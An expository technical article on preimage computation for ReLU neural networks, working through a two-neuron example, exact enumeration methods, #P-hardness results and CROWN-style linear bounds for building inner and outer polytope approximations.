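# Under-approximating and over-approximating the preimage of an output set for ReLU neural networks

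## Preimages, polytopes and ReLU networks

The preimage of a set of outputs under a function is the set of all inputs that the function maps into that set. Under $f(x) = x^2$, for instance, the preimage of the interval from 1 to 4 consists of two intervals, one from −2 to −1 and one from 1 to 2. A neural network is also a function, which turns a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, into another list of numbers, such as scores for "brake" and "accelerate". The preimage of "brake" is the set of all situations in which the network brakes. For networks of practical size, nobody can compute this set exactly in reasonable time, so most work constructs simpler sets that provably lie inside the preimage or provably enclose it.

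Much of that work concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron (short for rectified linear unit) forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two neurons, whose inputs are

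$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

and its single output is

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - 1.$$

At the point (1, 0) both neurons receive 1, so $g = 1$. At (0, 0) both receive 0, so $g = -1$.

### One linear function per activation pattern

Suppose someone specifies in advance which neurons are active. Every ReLU then either passes its input through unchanged or replaces it with zero, and the whole network collapses into one linear function plus a constant. With only the first neuron active, for example, the small network computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The list of active and inactive neurons is the activation pattern, and the inputs that produce a given pattern form one piece of the input space. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write the function on each piece as $Tx + t$, where the matrix $T$ and the vector $t$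 follow directly from the weights and the pattern. For a network with one hidden layer this is

$$f(x) = W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1, W_2$ are the weights, $b_1, b_2$ the constants, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one.

More layers don't change this, because on a fixed pattern the inputs to the second layer are also linear in $x$. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with inputs $x$ and $y$ and two hidden layers of three neurons. In one pattern, the first two neurons of each layer are active and the third is not. The first-layer neurons receive $x$, $y$ and $-y$, so the pattern requires $x > 0$ and $y > 0$, and the layer outputs $x$, $y$ and 0. The second layer then computes $y - x$, $y$ and 0, which adds the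 requirement $y > x$. The last layer subtracts the second of these from the first and adds the third, so the network outputs $-x$ on the wedge where $x > 0$ and $y > x$.

Every condition in that derivation is a linear inequality. The same is true in general, so each piece is a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Neighbouring pieces meet where some neuron receives exactly zero. That neuron outputs zero whether we treat it as active or inactive, so the two formulas agree on the shared boundary and the network's function is continuous.

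Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Their example network has seven regions if one counts activation patterns but only three if one counts distinct linear functions. Activation patterns are convenient for computing preimages because each has its own inequalities and its own formula, but the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

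### Input region, output set, preimage

Two choices turn this into a well-posed problem. The first is the input region $C$, a bounded box that gives each input coordinate a lower and an upper limit. The second is the output set $O$, the outputs of interest, which linear inequalities describe. The preimage is

$$f_C^{-1}(O) = \{x \in C : f(x) \in O\}.$$

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for under- and over-approximating preimages, calls this the restricted preimage because it excludes inputs outside the box. For the small network above, let $C$ be the square $[-1, 1]^2$ and $O$ be the set of outputs with $g \ge 0$.

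A classifier's decision can also be expressed as an output set defined by linear inequalities. The network produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so it picks class 1 when $y_1 - y_i \ge 0$ for every other class $i$, counting ties in favour of class 1. Zhang and colleagues use a parking task with four lots in a two-by-two grid. The inputs are a vehicle's coordinates in $[0, 2]^2$, and the network has two hidden layers of ten neurons and four output scores. The output set for "lot 1" is defined by $y_1 - y_2 \ge 0$, $y_1 - y_3 \ge 0$ and $y_1 - y_4 \ge 0$. Its preimage is the area that the network labels as lot 1, which may differ from the area that lot 1 occupies because the network can make mistakes.

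The differences $y_1 - y_i$ are linear in the scores, so one can append a final layer that computes them. The output set then consists of all vectors with nonnegative entries. For a two-class classifier, the output $g$ of the small network can serve as such a difference.

### The exact preimage of the small network

The first neuron switches on or off along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and the second along $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles of area 1, one for each activation pattern.

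| Active neurons | Piece of the square | $g$ on the piece | Corners of the part with $g \ge 0$ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | right | $2x_1 - 1$ | (½, ½), (1, 1), (1, −1), (½, −½) | 0.75 |
| first only | top | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | (0, 1), (1, 1), (½, ½) | 0.25 |
| second only | bottom | $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | (0, −1), (1, −1), (½, −½) | 0.25 |
| neither | left | $-1$ | none | 0 |

On the right-hand piece $x_2$ cancels, and $g \ge 0$ means $x_1 \ge ½$. This condition cuts off the tip of the triangle at half its height, which removes a quarter of its area and leaves 0.75. On the top piece the condition is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, which leaves a smaller triangle with base 1, height ½ and area 0.25. The bottom piece is its mirror image. Where both neurons are inactive, the output is −1, so no points there belong to the preimage. The preimage therefore has area 1.25 out of the square's 4, or 31.25%.

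Together, the three parts look like a square bracket that opens to the left, with arms along the top and bottom edges. The tips of the arms, (0, 1) and (0, −1), belong to the preimage, since $g = 0$ at each. Their midpoint, (0, 0), does not, since $g = -1$ there. So the preimage isn't convex, because a convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

This matters because of the shapes that algorithms can handle easily. A polytope is a bounded set that finitely many linear inequalities define, and every polytope is convex, because a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds everywhere between them. No single polytope can equal this preimage, then, although three of them together do. The usual format for an answer is accordingly a disjoint union of polytopes, a list of non-overlapping polytopes taken together as one set. (Neighbours in the list may touch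 along an edge, which has no area and can go to either side.)

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) studied a trained two-input network that accepts some points as familiar and rejects the rest. The preimage, which is the set of accepted points, was also not convex. They enclosed it with 40 lines. Even when an exact solver placed each line as close to the preimage as possible, the resulting polygon had 1.47 times the preimage's area.

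### Approximations from inside and from outside

An under-approximation is a set contained in the preimage. An over-approximation is a set that contains the preimage, and its false region is the part outside the preimage. The coverage ratio is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage (area, in two dimensions). It is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation, and a ratio closer to 1 is better in both cases.

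For the small network, the four-sided part on the right-hand piece is an under-approximation by itself. Its area is 0.75, so its coverage ratio is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. The right half of the square, $x_1 \ge 0$, is an over-approximation with area 2 and coverage ratio 1.6. Its false region is the gap between the two arms of the bracket, with area 0.75. The right half is also the smallest convex set that contains the preimage, so no over-approximation made of one polytope can have a coverage ratio below 1.6.

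Papers on the subject mostly call this number the approximation ratio. The algorithm in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) stops by default once the ratio reaches 0.9 for an under-approximation or 1.1 for an over-approximation. The exact volume of a real network's preimage is unknown, so researchers estimate the ratio from random samples, even when the containment is proved. Kotha and colleagues drew a million inputs for one of their tests.

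An algorithm is sound if it never returns an incorrect result. One that returned $x_1 \ge 0.4$ as an under-approximation for the small network would be unsound, because the point (0.4, 0) satisfies that inequality but $g = -0.2$ there. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the empty set is always a correct under-approximation, with coverage ratio 0, and the whole box is always a correct over-approximation, with coverage ratio 3.2 in this example. It is harder to get a coverage ratio close to 1 while staying sound.

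### How this differs from ordinary verification

Most research on neural network verification addresses a yes-or-no question: does every input in $C$ map into $O$? The field's annual competition uses the same format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each test instance as a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving that the property holds or for producing a valid counterexample. It gets nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, a penalty that suggests how much the field values soundness.

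For the small network, such a test shows that $g \ge 0$ does not hold on the whole square, because (0, 0) is a counterexample, and that $g < 0$ does not hold on the whole square either, because of (1, 0). Given only these two results, the share of inputs with $g \ge 0$ could still be 1% or 99%. The preimage gives both the share, 31.25%, and the location of those inputs.

The yes-or-no question depends only on the worst input, since the property holds if the lowest value of $g$ on the box is at least zero. A preimage algorithm has to follow the boundary everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues replace the worst-case objective with one based on volume. Many of the same techniques still apply to both problems. Their framework and α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, both rely on linear bounds, which are linear functions of the input that lie below and above the network's output everywhere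 on a region.

If an ordinary property holds, the preimage fills the whole input region. If the preimage fills only part of the region, a quantitative property can still hold. Zhang and colleagues define this as the network mapping at least a proportion $p$ of a set of inputs into the output set. For the square and $g \ge 0$, the property holds exactly when $p \le 0.3125$.

These definitions assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. On the edge from (0, 1) to (½, ½), $g$ is exactly zero, so a rounding error can make its computed value positive or negative. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had to make a special rule for such cases. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. Rounding can also put a proof about a preimage in doubt near the boundary.

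### What people want preimages for

Collision avoidance is the clearest case. Kotha and colleagues consider a simple vehicle, described by its position and velocity and steered by a neural network, and an obstacle that covers a small rectangle of states. A ReLU network can map the vehicle's current state to its next state, and the preimage of the obstacle under this network is the set of states from which the vehicle collides one step later. The preimage under ten chained copies of the network is the set of states that lead to a collision after ten steps.

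Björklund and colleagues apply preimages to partly covered images, such as one of a traffic sign with a sticker on it. The input region fixes the visible pixels and lets the covered ones take any value, so the volume of the preimage of the correct class, divided by the volume of the region, is the share of possible patches that leave the classification correct. This share gives every combination of colours equal weight unless the user supplies other weights. High values are normal because most random patches don't change the predicted class, but an attacker who can choose the patch needs only one that does.

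The detector of familiar inputs mentioned above has two scores for known classes, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and a third, $y_2$, for "unfamiliar". It accepts an input when $\max(y_0, y_1) \ge y_2$. This condition holds when either $y_0 \ge y_2$ or $y_1 \ge y_2$, so it isn't a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. Extra ReLU neurons can compute the maximum, which turns the condition into a single linear inequality on the network's outputs. The preimage is the set of inputs the detector accepts, and comparing it with the training data shows whether the detector also accepts inputs far from that data.

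Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) combine preimages with ordinary verification in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. They train a network to mark the states from which a control system will stay safe. The network's errors are states that it marks as safe although they break a safety constraint or lead, one step later, to a state that it doesn't mark as safe. The network is correct exactly when there are no such states. While errors remain, they approximate the set of errors, draw states from it and retrain the network on them, which shortened the time to a proven certificate on all their benchmarks. An ordinary verifier still has to prove that no errors remain.

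## Computing the preimage exactly, and why it does not scale

The method used to compute the exact preimage for the small network works for any ReLU network. It goes through the activation patterns one at a time and solves a linear problem on each, but it does not scale because there are too many patterns.

### One polytope per activation pattern

A fixed pattern gives one linear inequality per neuron. Together with the limits of the input region $C$, these inequalities define the pattern's piece, which we can write as $Ax \le b$. On that piece the network computes $Tx + t$. If the output set consists of all $y$ with $Hy \le k$, substituting $Tx + t$ for $y$ turns the output condition into a condition on the input. The piece's share of the preimage is then

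$$\{x : Ax \le b, \;\; HTx \le k - Ht\}.$$

This set is a polytope, and solving a linear program (optimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities) determines whether it is empty. The exact preimage is the union of the non-empty polytopes over all patterns.

In the small network, the pattern with only the first neuron active gives seven inequalities: two from the neurons, four from the square and one from the output condition. Three of them, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, $x_2 \ge x_1$ and $x_2 \le 1$, are enough to define the top part of the preimage, so the other four are redundant.

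Matoba and Fleuret (2020) computed exact preimages with a method that, according to Zhang and colleagues, splits the input region into the subregions where the network is linear. The method is feasible for small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports exact preimages for nine of these networks, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons and one output for each of nine advisories. The inputs are the relative altitude of two aircraft, their climb rates and a time. The intruder's climb rate is fixed, so only three inputs vary. The exact preimage of one advisory consisted of 131 polytopes on average.

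### How many patterns there are

With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ conceivable patterns, which for 21 neurons means 2,097,152. An answer with 131 polytopes suggests that most of them never occur, and geometry explains why. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a line. The $k$-th line crosses at most $k-1$ earlier lines, so it adds at most $k$ new pieces, and $n$ lines cut the plane into at most $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ pieces. For $d$ inputs the corresponding limit is

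$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k},$$

which grows roughly like $n^d$ when $d$ is fixed. Two neurons and two inputs give 4, the number of triangles in the small network. The collision-avoidance networks, with 21 neurons and three varying inputs, can have at most 1,562 pieces.

For deeper networks the limits multiply. Inside any piece that the earlier layers leave, the inputs to the next layer are linear in $x$, so that layer can cut the piece only as often as the formula allows. With $n_l$ neurons in layer $l$, the total is at most

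$$\prod_{l} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n_l}{k}.$$

Actual networks tend to have far fewer pieces than this. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, cite $N^d$ as a better empirical approximation for $N$ neurons in total. Their own examples with two inputs come out lower still:

| Network | Neurons | Conceivable patterns | Multiplied limit | $N^2$ | Pieces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
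| Random weights, two layers of 10 | 20 | about 1 million | 3,136 | 400 | 166 |
| Learned oscillator, two layers of 20 | 40 | about 1 trillion | 44,521 | 1,600 | 248 |
| Ten chained copies of the oscillator | 400 | about 3 × 10¹²⁰ | about 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 160,000 | 33,946 |

This helps only when there are few inputs, because $d$ is the exponent. For 300 neurons and five inputs, $N^d$ is about 2.4 trillion. When a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, which is common for images, the sum for that layer equals $2^{n_l}$ and the geometric argument doesn't help. Vincent and Schwager put the number of pieces at 100,000 to a million for networks with only a few hundred neurons, and they know of no method that estimates it accurately without enumerating them.

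### Marching from one piece to the next

Testing every activation pattern is wasteful if most never occur. Vincent and Schwager (2020) introduced *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, which visits only the patterns that do occur. The algorithm evaluates the network at a starting point, reads off the activation pattern and writes down its inequalities. It then discards the redundant ones, solving at most one linear program per neuron. Each remaining inequality defines a face of the piece, and a neighbouring piece lies on the other side unless that face is on the edge of the input region. The algorithm works out the neighbour's pattern, adds it to a list of patterns to visit if it is new, and continues until the list is empty. To get the preimage, it intersects each piece with the output condition as it goes.

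In the small network, the march starts from (½, 0), where both neurons are active and the piece is the right-hand triangle. One side of this triangle is an edge of the square. Crossing $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ switches off the second neuron and leads to the top triangle, while crossing $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ switches off the first and leads to the bottom triangle. The march can reach the left-hand triangle from either of these.

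In a deeper network, flipping the one neuron that defines the shared face isn't always enough. A neuron in a later layer may receive exactly zero throughout a piece because every neuron feeding it is inactive. Its inequality is then $0 \le 0$, which holds everywhere and has no boundary. When an earlier neuron switches on, the inequality can become a real constraint, so the algorithm has to recompute it before deciding whether the later neuron is active.

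Marching produces usable results before it finishes, whereas earlier layer-by-layer exact methods deliver the whole set at the end. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with five inputs and 300 neurons each. These networks should never advise "Clear of Conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that violate this rule, marching found a polytope of violations in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest layer-by-layer method took more than five seconds. For two networks that satisfy it, marching had to cover the whole set of relevant situations and took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method. Exact computation is therefore manageable at 300 neurons, at least for one property on a restricted set of inputs.

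The 2022 paper adds a shortcut for preimages that are a single connected set. The search starts inside the preimage and never goes beyond the neighbouring pieces. The preimage is guaranteed to be connected if the output set is connected and the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. For the ten chained oscillator networks, the shortcut reduced the number of pieces to visit from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. But a homeomorphism needs as many outputs as inputs, so the guarantee can apply to a network that maps a vehicle's state to its next state but not to most classifiers.

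Their largest example models an aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images. The network that combines camera, controller and motion has just two inputs, the distance from the centreline and the heading error, but it has 93,298 pieces. Enumerating them took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per piece.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Another way to avoid a long list is to write the union of polytopes as one compact formula. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary coefficients, which are either −1 or 1, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. The graph of a ReLU over an interval is two line segments, one flat and one sloping, and one binary coefficient can select between them.

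*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) connects these descriptions layer by layer into a formula for all input-output pairs. Adding equations that force the output into the output set, then keeping only the input coordinates, gives the exact preimage. Each neuron adds six continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and five equations. The construction in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) needs only four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations per neuron. In the earlier *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), the description grew exponentially.

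The formula still encodes the activation patterns, as combinations of binary coefficients. For the small network, two binary coefficients give four combinations, one per triangle, and the output condition rules out one of them. In general, $n$ binary coefficients represent up to $2^n$ polytopes. Even checking whether the set is empty requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables can take only discrete values. All known algorithms for these programs take exponential time in the worst case.

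Zhang, Zhang and Xu compared their method with marching on a learned pendulum model with 12 neurons. They computed the exact set of states that reach a target after each number of steps from 1 to 50. This took 0.891 seconds in total, against 69.8 seconds for marching. The set for five steps has 60 binary coefficients, so there are about $10^{18}$ combinations, of which only 31 satisfy the equations. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of hybrid zonotopes somewhat, because marching returns an explicit list of polytopes, while the formula leaves the 31 valid combinations to be found. In the same paper's second example, writing down the sets took 0.007 seconds and using them to prove safety took another 0.56 seconds.

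Examples of exact preimage computation have stayed small. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) looks for the inputs where the output of a network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons exceeds a threshold. Even for this network, describing the convex hull of that set, the smallest convex set containing it, takes 2,047 coefficients and 1,792 equations. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verification tool that includes hybrid zonotopes and reports that they scale only to small networks for now.

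More recent methods can be exact, but they give up exactness as networks grow. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) merges neurons before the analysis and over-approximates the set of possible outputs rather than the preimage. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes preimages for networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next. The user limits the number of binary coefficients. Only unstable neurons, whose inputs could be negative or positive given the computed bounds, need one. The preimage is exact only if the limit is high enough for every unstable neuron. Otherwise, the method ranks these neurons by the area of the triangle that encloses the two line segments of each ReLU, and replaces the segments with the triangle for some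 of them, which gives an over-approximation.

### Why a better algorithm is unlikely to help

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any exact method will scale in general. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that ordinary verification is NP-complete. Problems in NP ask whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a nonzero count means one does, and it can be much harder. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in #P, and a #P-complete problem is also in #P.

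Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting the inputs that a network maps into a given output set is #P-complete. (They count points on a finite grid, which can be as fine as the computer's number format.) The proof starts from logical formulas made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", where each variable is true (1) or false (0). A ReLU network can evaluate such a clause as

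$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if all are false. By adding up the clauses, a network can check a whole formula. The inputs in the preimage then correspond one-to-one to the assignments that make the formula true, so whoever counts the first has counted the second, and counting the second is a known #P-complete problem.

Listing the preimage also reveals the count, so exact enumeration is #P-hard, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. Computing the count alone is already #P-hard, so the difficulty is not just the length of the list. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within a constant factor of the count. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the true count is zero, so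 it would answer the NP-complete question. This last result does not rule out randomised methods, which accept a small chance of error.

These are worst-case results, and the hard cases need many inputs, because a formula with 100 variables needs a network with 100 inputs. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the multiplied limit above is polynomial in the number of neurons. This is consistent with marching, which works on networks with hundreds of neurons as long as they have only two inputs.

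The exact counter in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* slows down quickly as inputs are added. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains any violations and whether it contains any safe points. If it contains both, the counter halves the box and repeats. On networks with two layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Part of the problem is that boxes can't exactly fit a slanted edge. In the small network, the edge of the preimage from (0, 1) to (½, ½) is slanted, so some box always has points on both sides of it, and the halving stops only because the grid is finite.

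### Symbolic interpolation

Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) made an early move from exact to approximate preimages by using interpolants from logic. An interpolant for two conditions that no point can satisfy together is a formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables they share. For the small network, if the first condition is that $x$ lies in the square and $g \ge 0$, and the second is $x_1 \le -½$, then $x_1 \ge 0$ is an interpolant. It has no variables for the neurons or the output, and because it follows from the first condition, it describes an over-approximation of the preimage. Applying the same idea to $g < 0$ and negating the result gives an under-approximation.

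The resulting formula can be much simpler than a list of polytopes, but Zhang and colleagues describe the computation needed to find it as exponential in the number of hidden neurons. To construct an interpolant, a solver first has to prove that the two conditions conflict. Each ReLU splits that proof into an active and an inactive case, so in the worst case the solver works through all $2^n$ patterns. The solver still reasons about the network exactly, even though the formula it produces is approximate. Avoiding the exponential computation requires approximating the network as well, with linear bounds that cover both cases of a neuron at once.

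## Building one polytope from linear bounds on the network

Linear bounds replace each ReLU with a line below it and a line above it, so the whole network lies between two linear functions of the input. Requiring either function to be nonnegative gives a linear inequality, so these bounds can be used to define polytopes.

The technique comes from ordinary verification. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version called CROWN. This kind of bound propagation is still in use. Ladner and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, as combining it with splitting.

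### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose we know that a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$ everywhere on the input region. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and outputs $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is always inactive and outputs zero. Such a neuron is stable, and a single linear function describes it exactly. Only unstable neurons, with $l < 0 < u$, need an approximation:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

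The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The graph is flat and then rises, so it stays below that line. The gap is widest at $z = 0$, where it equals $-ul/(u - l)$. The lower line passes through the origin with slope $\alpha$. It is at most $z$ for positive $z$ and at most zero for negative $z$, so it never exceeds the ReLU. It is exact where the neuron is active if $\alpha = 1$, and where the neuron is inactive if $\alpha = 0$.

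In the small network, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both range from −2 to 2 on the square. Both neurons are therefore unstable, with the bounds

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} z + 1$$

and a gap of 1 between the ReLU and its upper line at $z = 0$.

Any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, used the slope of the upper line, $u/(u - l)$. CROWN uses $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, $\alpha l^2/2 + (1 - \alpha)u^2/2$, which is linear in $\alpha$ and therefore smallest at 0 or 1. On two large image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues certified perturbations 19% to 26% larger with CROWN than with Fast-Lin.

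### From the output back to the input

Lines around single neurons have to be combined into bounds on the whole network. Backward propagation does this one layer at a time, starting at the output. Write the output as a weighted sum over the last hidden layer:

$$g = \sum_j c_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j) + d.$$

A lower bound on $g$ requires replacing each term with one that is never larger. This means using the neuron's lower line when $c_j$ is positive and its upper line when $c_j$ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. An upper bound on $g$ uses the opposite lines.

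The result is linear in the $z_j$, and each $z_j$ is in turn a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Substituting these sums and collecting terms gives new coefficients $c_j$ for the previous layer. The same step then repeats until only the inputs $x$ are left. Leaving out the constants inside the network, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, write the lower bound for a network with $L$ weight matrices as

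$$W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)} x + b,$$

where each diagonal matrix $D$ holds the slopes of the chosen lines and $b$ collects the constants from the upper lines. This has the same form as the formula for a fixed activation pattern, except that the diagonal entries can now be anything from 0 to 1.

In the small network both output weights are 1, so the lower bound uses the two lower lines and the upper bound uses the two upper lines:

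$$g \ge \alpha_1 (x_1 + x_2) + \alpha_2 (x_1 - x_2) - 1,$$

$$g \le \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) - 1 = x_1 + 1.$$

To see the sign rule at work, change the output to $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. Its lower bound needs the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ this gives

$$h \ge z_1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} z_2 + 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 + \tfrac{3}{2} x_2 - 1.$$

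Using the lower line with slope 1 for both neurons would give $z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2$, which is not a lower bound on $h$ because at (−1, 1) it equals 2, while $h = 0$.

The method also needs $l$ and $u$ for every neuron. In the first hidden layer, they follow from the limits of the box. For a deeper neuron, the tool treats the neuron's input as if it were the network's output, propagates bounds back from there, and takes the minimum of the lower bound over the box as $l$ and the maximum of the upper bound as $u$. These ranges are usually too wide. For example, if another neuron received $g$ as its input, the true range would be −1 to 1, but the upper bound $x_1 + 1$ gives $u = 2$, and the lower bound gives $l = -1$ with both $\alpha$ at 0 and $l = -3$ with both at 1. A wider range means looser lines for that neuron, so errors build up with depth.

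Xu and colleagues therefore tune $\alpha$ for these intermediate ranges as well as for the output. Their bounds can be tighter than those from a linear program with fixed ranges, even though the linear program can use both extreme lower lines of each neuron at once.

This construction takes polynomial time. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each, bounding the last layer takes on the order of $mn^3$ operations. The earlier layers need their bounds first, which brings the total to about $m^2n^3$. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN handled a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

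### One polytope inside the preimage and one around it

Let the output set consist of $K$ inequalities, and let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be the quantities that must be nonnegative. An extra linear layer can compute them, so each $g_i$ gets its own lower bound $\underline{g}_i$ and upper bound $\overline{g}_i$. In *PREMAP*, Zhang and colleagues turn these into two polytopes:

$$\underline{T} = \{x \in C : \underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i\}, \qquad \overline{T} = \{x \in C : \overline{g}_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i\}.$$

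The polytope $\underline{T}$ is an under-approximation of the preimage. If $x$ is in $\underline{T}$, then $x \in C$ and $g_i(x) \ge \underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0$ for every $i$, so $x$ is in the preimage.

The second polytope, $\overline{T}$, over-approximates the preimage. If $x$ is in the preimage, then $x \in C$ and $\overline{g}_i(x) \ge g_i(x) \ge 0$ for every $i$, so $x$ is in $\overline{T}$.

Both proofs use the bounds only at points of $C$, and they can be wrong outside $C$. The upper line of an unstable neuron is below the ReLU wherever $z$ is outside the range from $l$ to $u$. For example, the point (−2, 4) lies outside the square and has $g = 1$, but $x_1 + 1 = -1$ there. Without the restriction to the square, the inequality $x_1 + 1 \ge 0$ would wrongly exclude this point.

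Lower bounds can also fail outside the box. The bound $g \ge 2x_1 - 1$ holds on the whole plane because the line $\alpha z$ lies below the ReLU for every $z$, but the lower bound on $h$ contains an upper line and gives 0.5 at (3, 0), where $h = 0$. So both polytopes have to include the limits of the box. Splitting the region helps because smaller regions have narrower ranges and tighter lines.

An ordinary verifier uses the same lower bounds to certify a whole box. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN does this by checking the minimum of the linear lower bound over the box. If the minimum is at least zero for every $g_i$, then $\underline{T}$ is the whole box. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classes CROWN as sound but incomplete, because the outcome is "unknown"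 when the minimum is too low. The polytope is still useful in that case, since it can contain a large part of the box even if a lower bound is negative near one corner.

### The small network before any splitting

For the small network, the lower bound depends on the two slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$:

| $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ | Lower bound on $g$ | Under-approximation | Area | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
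| 1, 1 | $2x_1 - 1$ | $x_1 \ge ½$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | triangle at the upper right corner | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ½, ½ | $x_1 - 1$ | right edge only | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | $-1$ | empty | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the best possible choice. The upper bound $x_1 + 1$ has no slopes to choose and is nonnegative everywhere on the square, so the over-approximation is the whole square, with area 4 and coverage ratio 3.2.

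CROWN's rule selects the first row, but only because it sets $\alpha = 1$ when $u = |l|$. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is 2 for every $\alpha$, so it is the same whether the coverage ratio is 0.8 or the set is empty. With Fast-Lin's slope of ½, the polytope is only an edge.

The under-approximation works well because $\alpha = 1$ is exact for active neurons. Both neurons are active on the right-hand triangle of the square, so the lower bound equals $g$ there and the polytope contains all of that part of the preimage. It misses only the ends of the two arms, triangles of area ⅛ each. There, one neuron is inactive and outputs zero, but the lower line equals its negative input.

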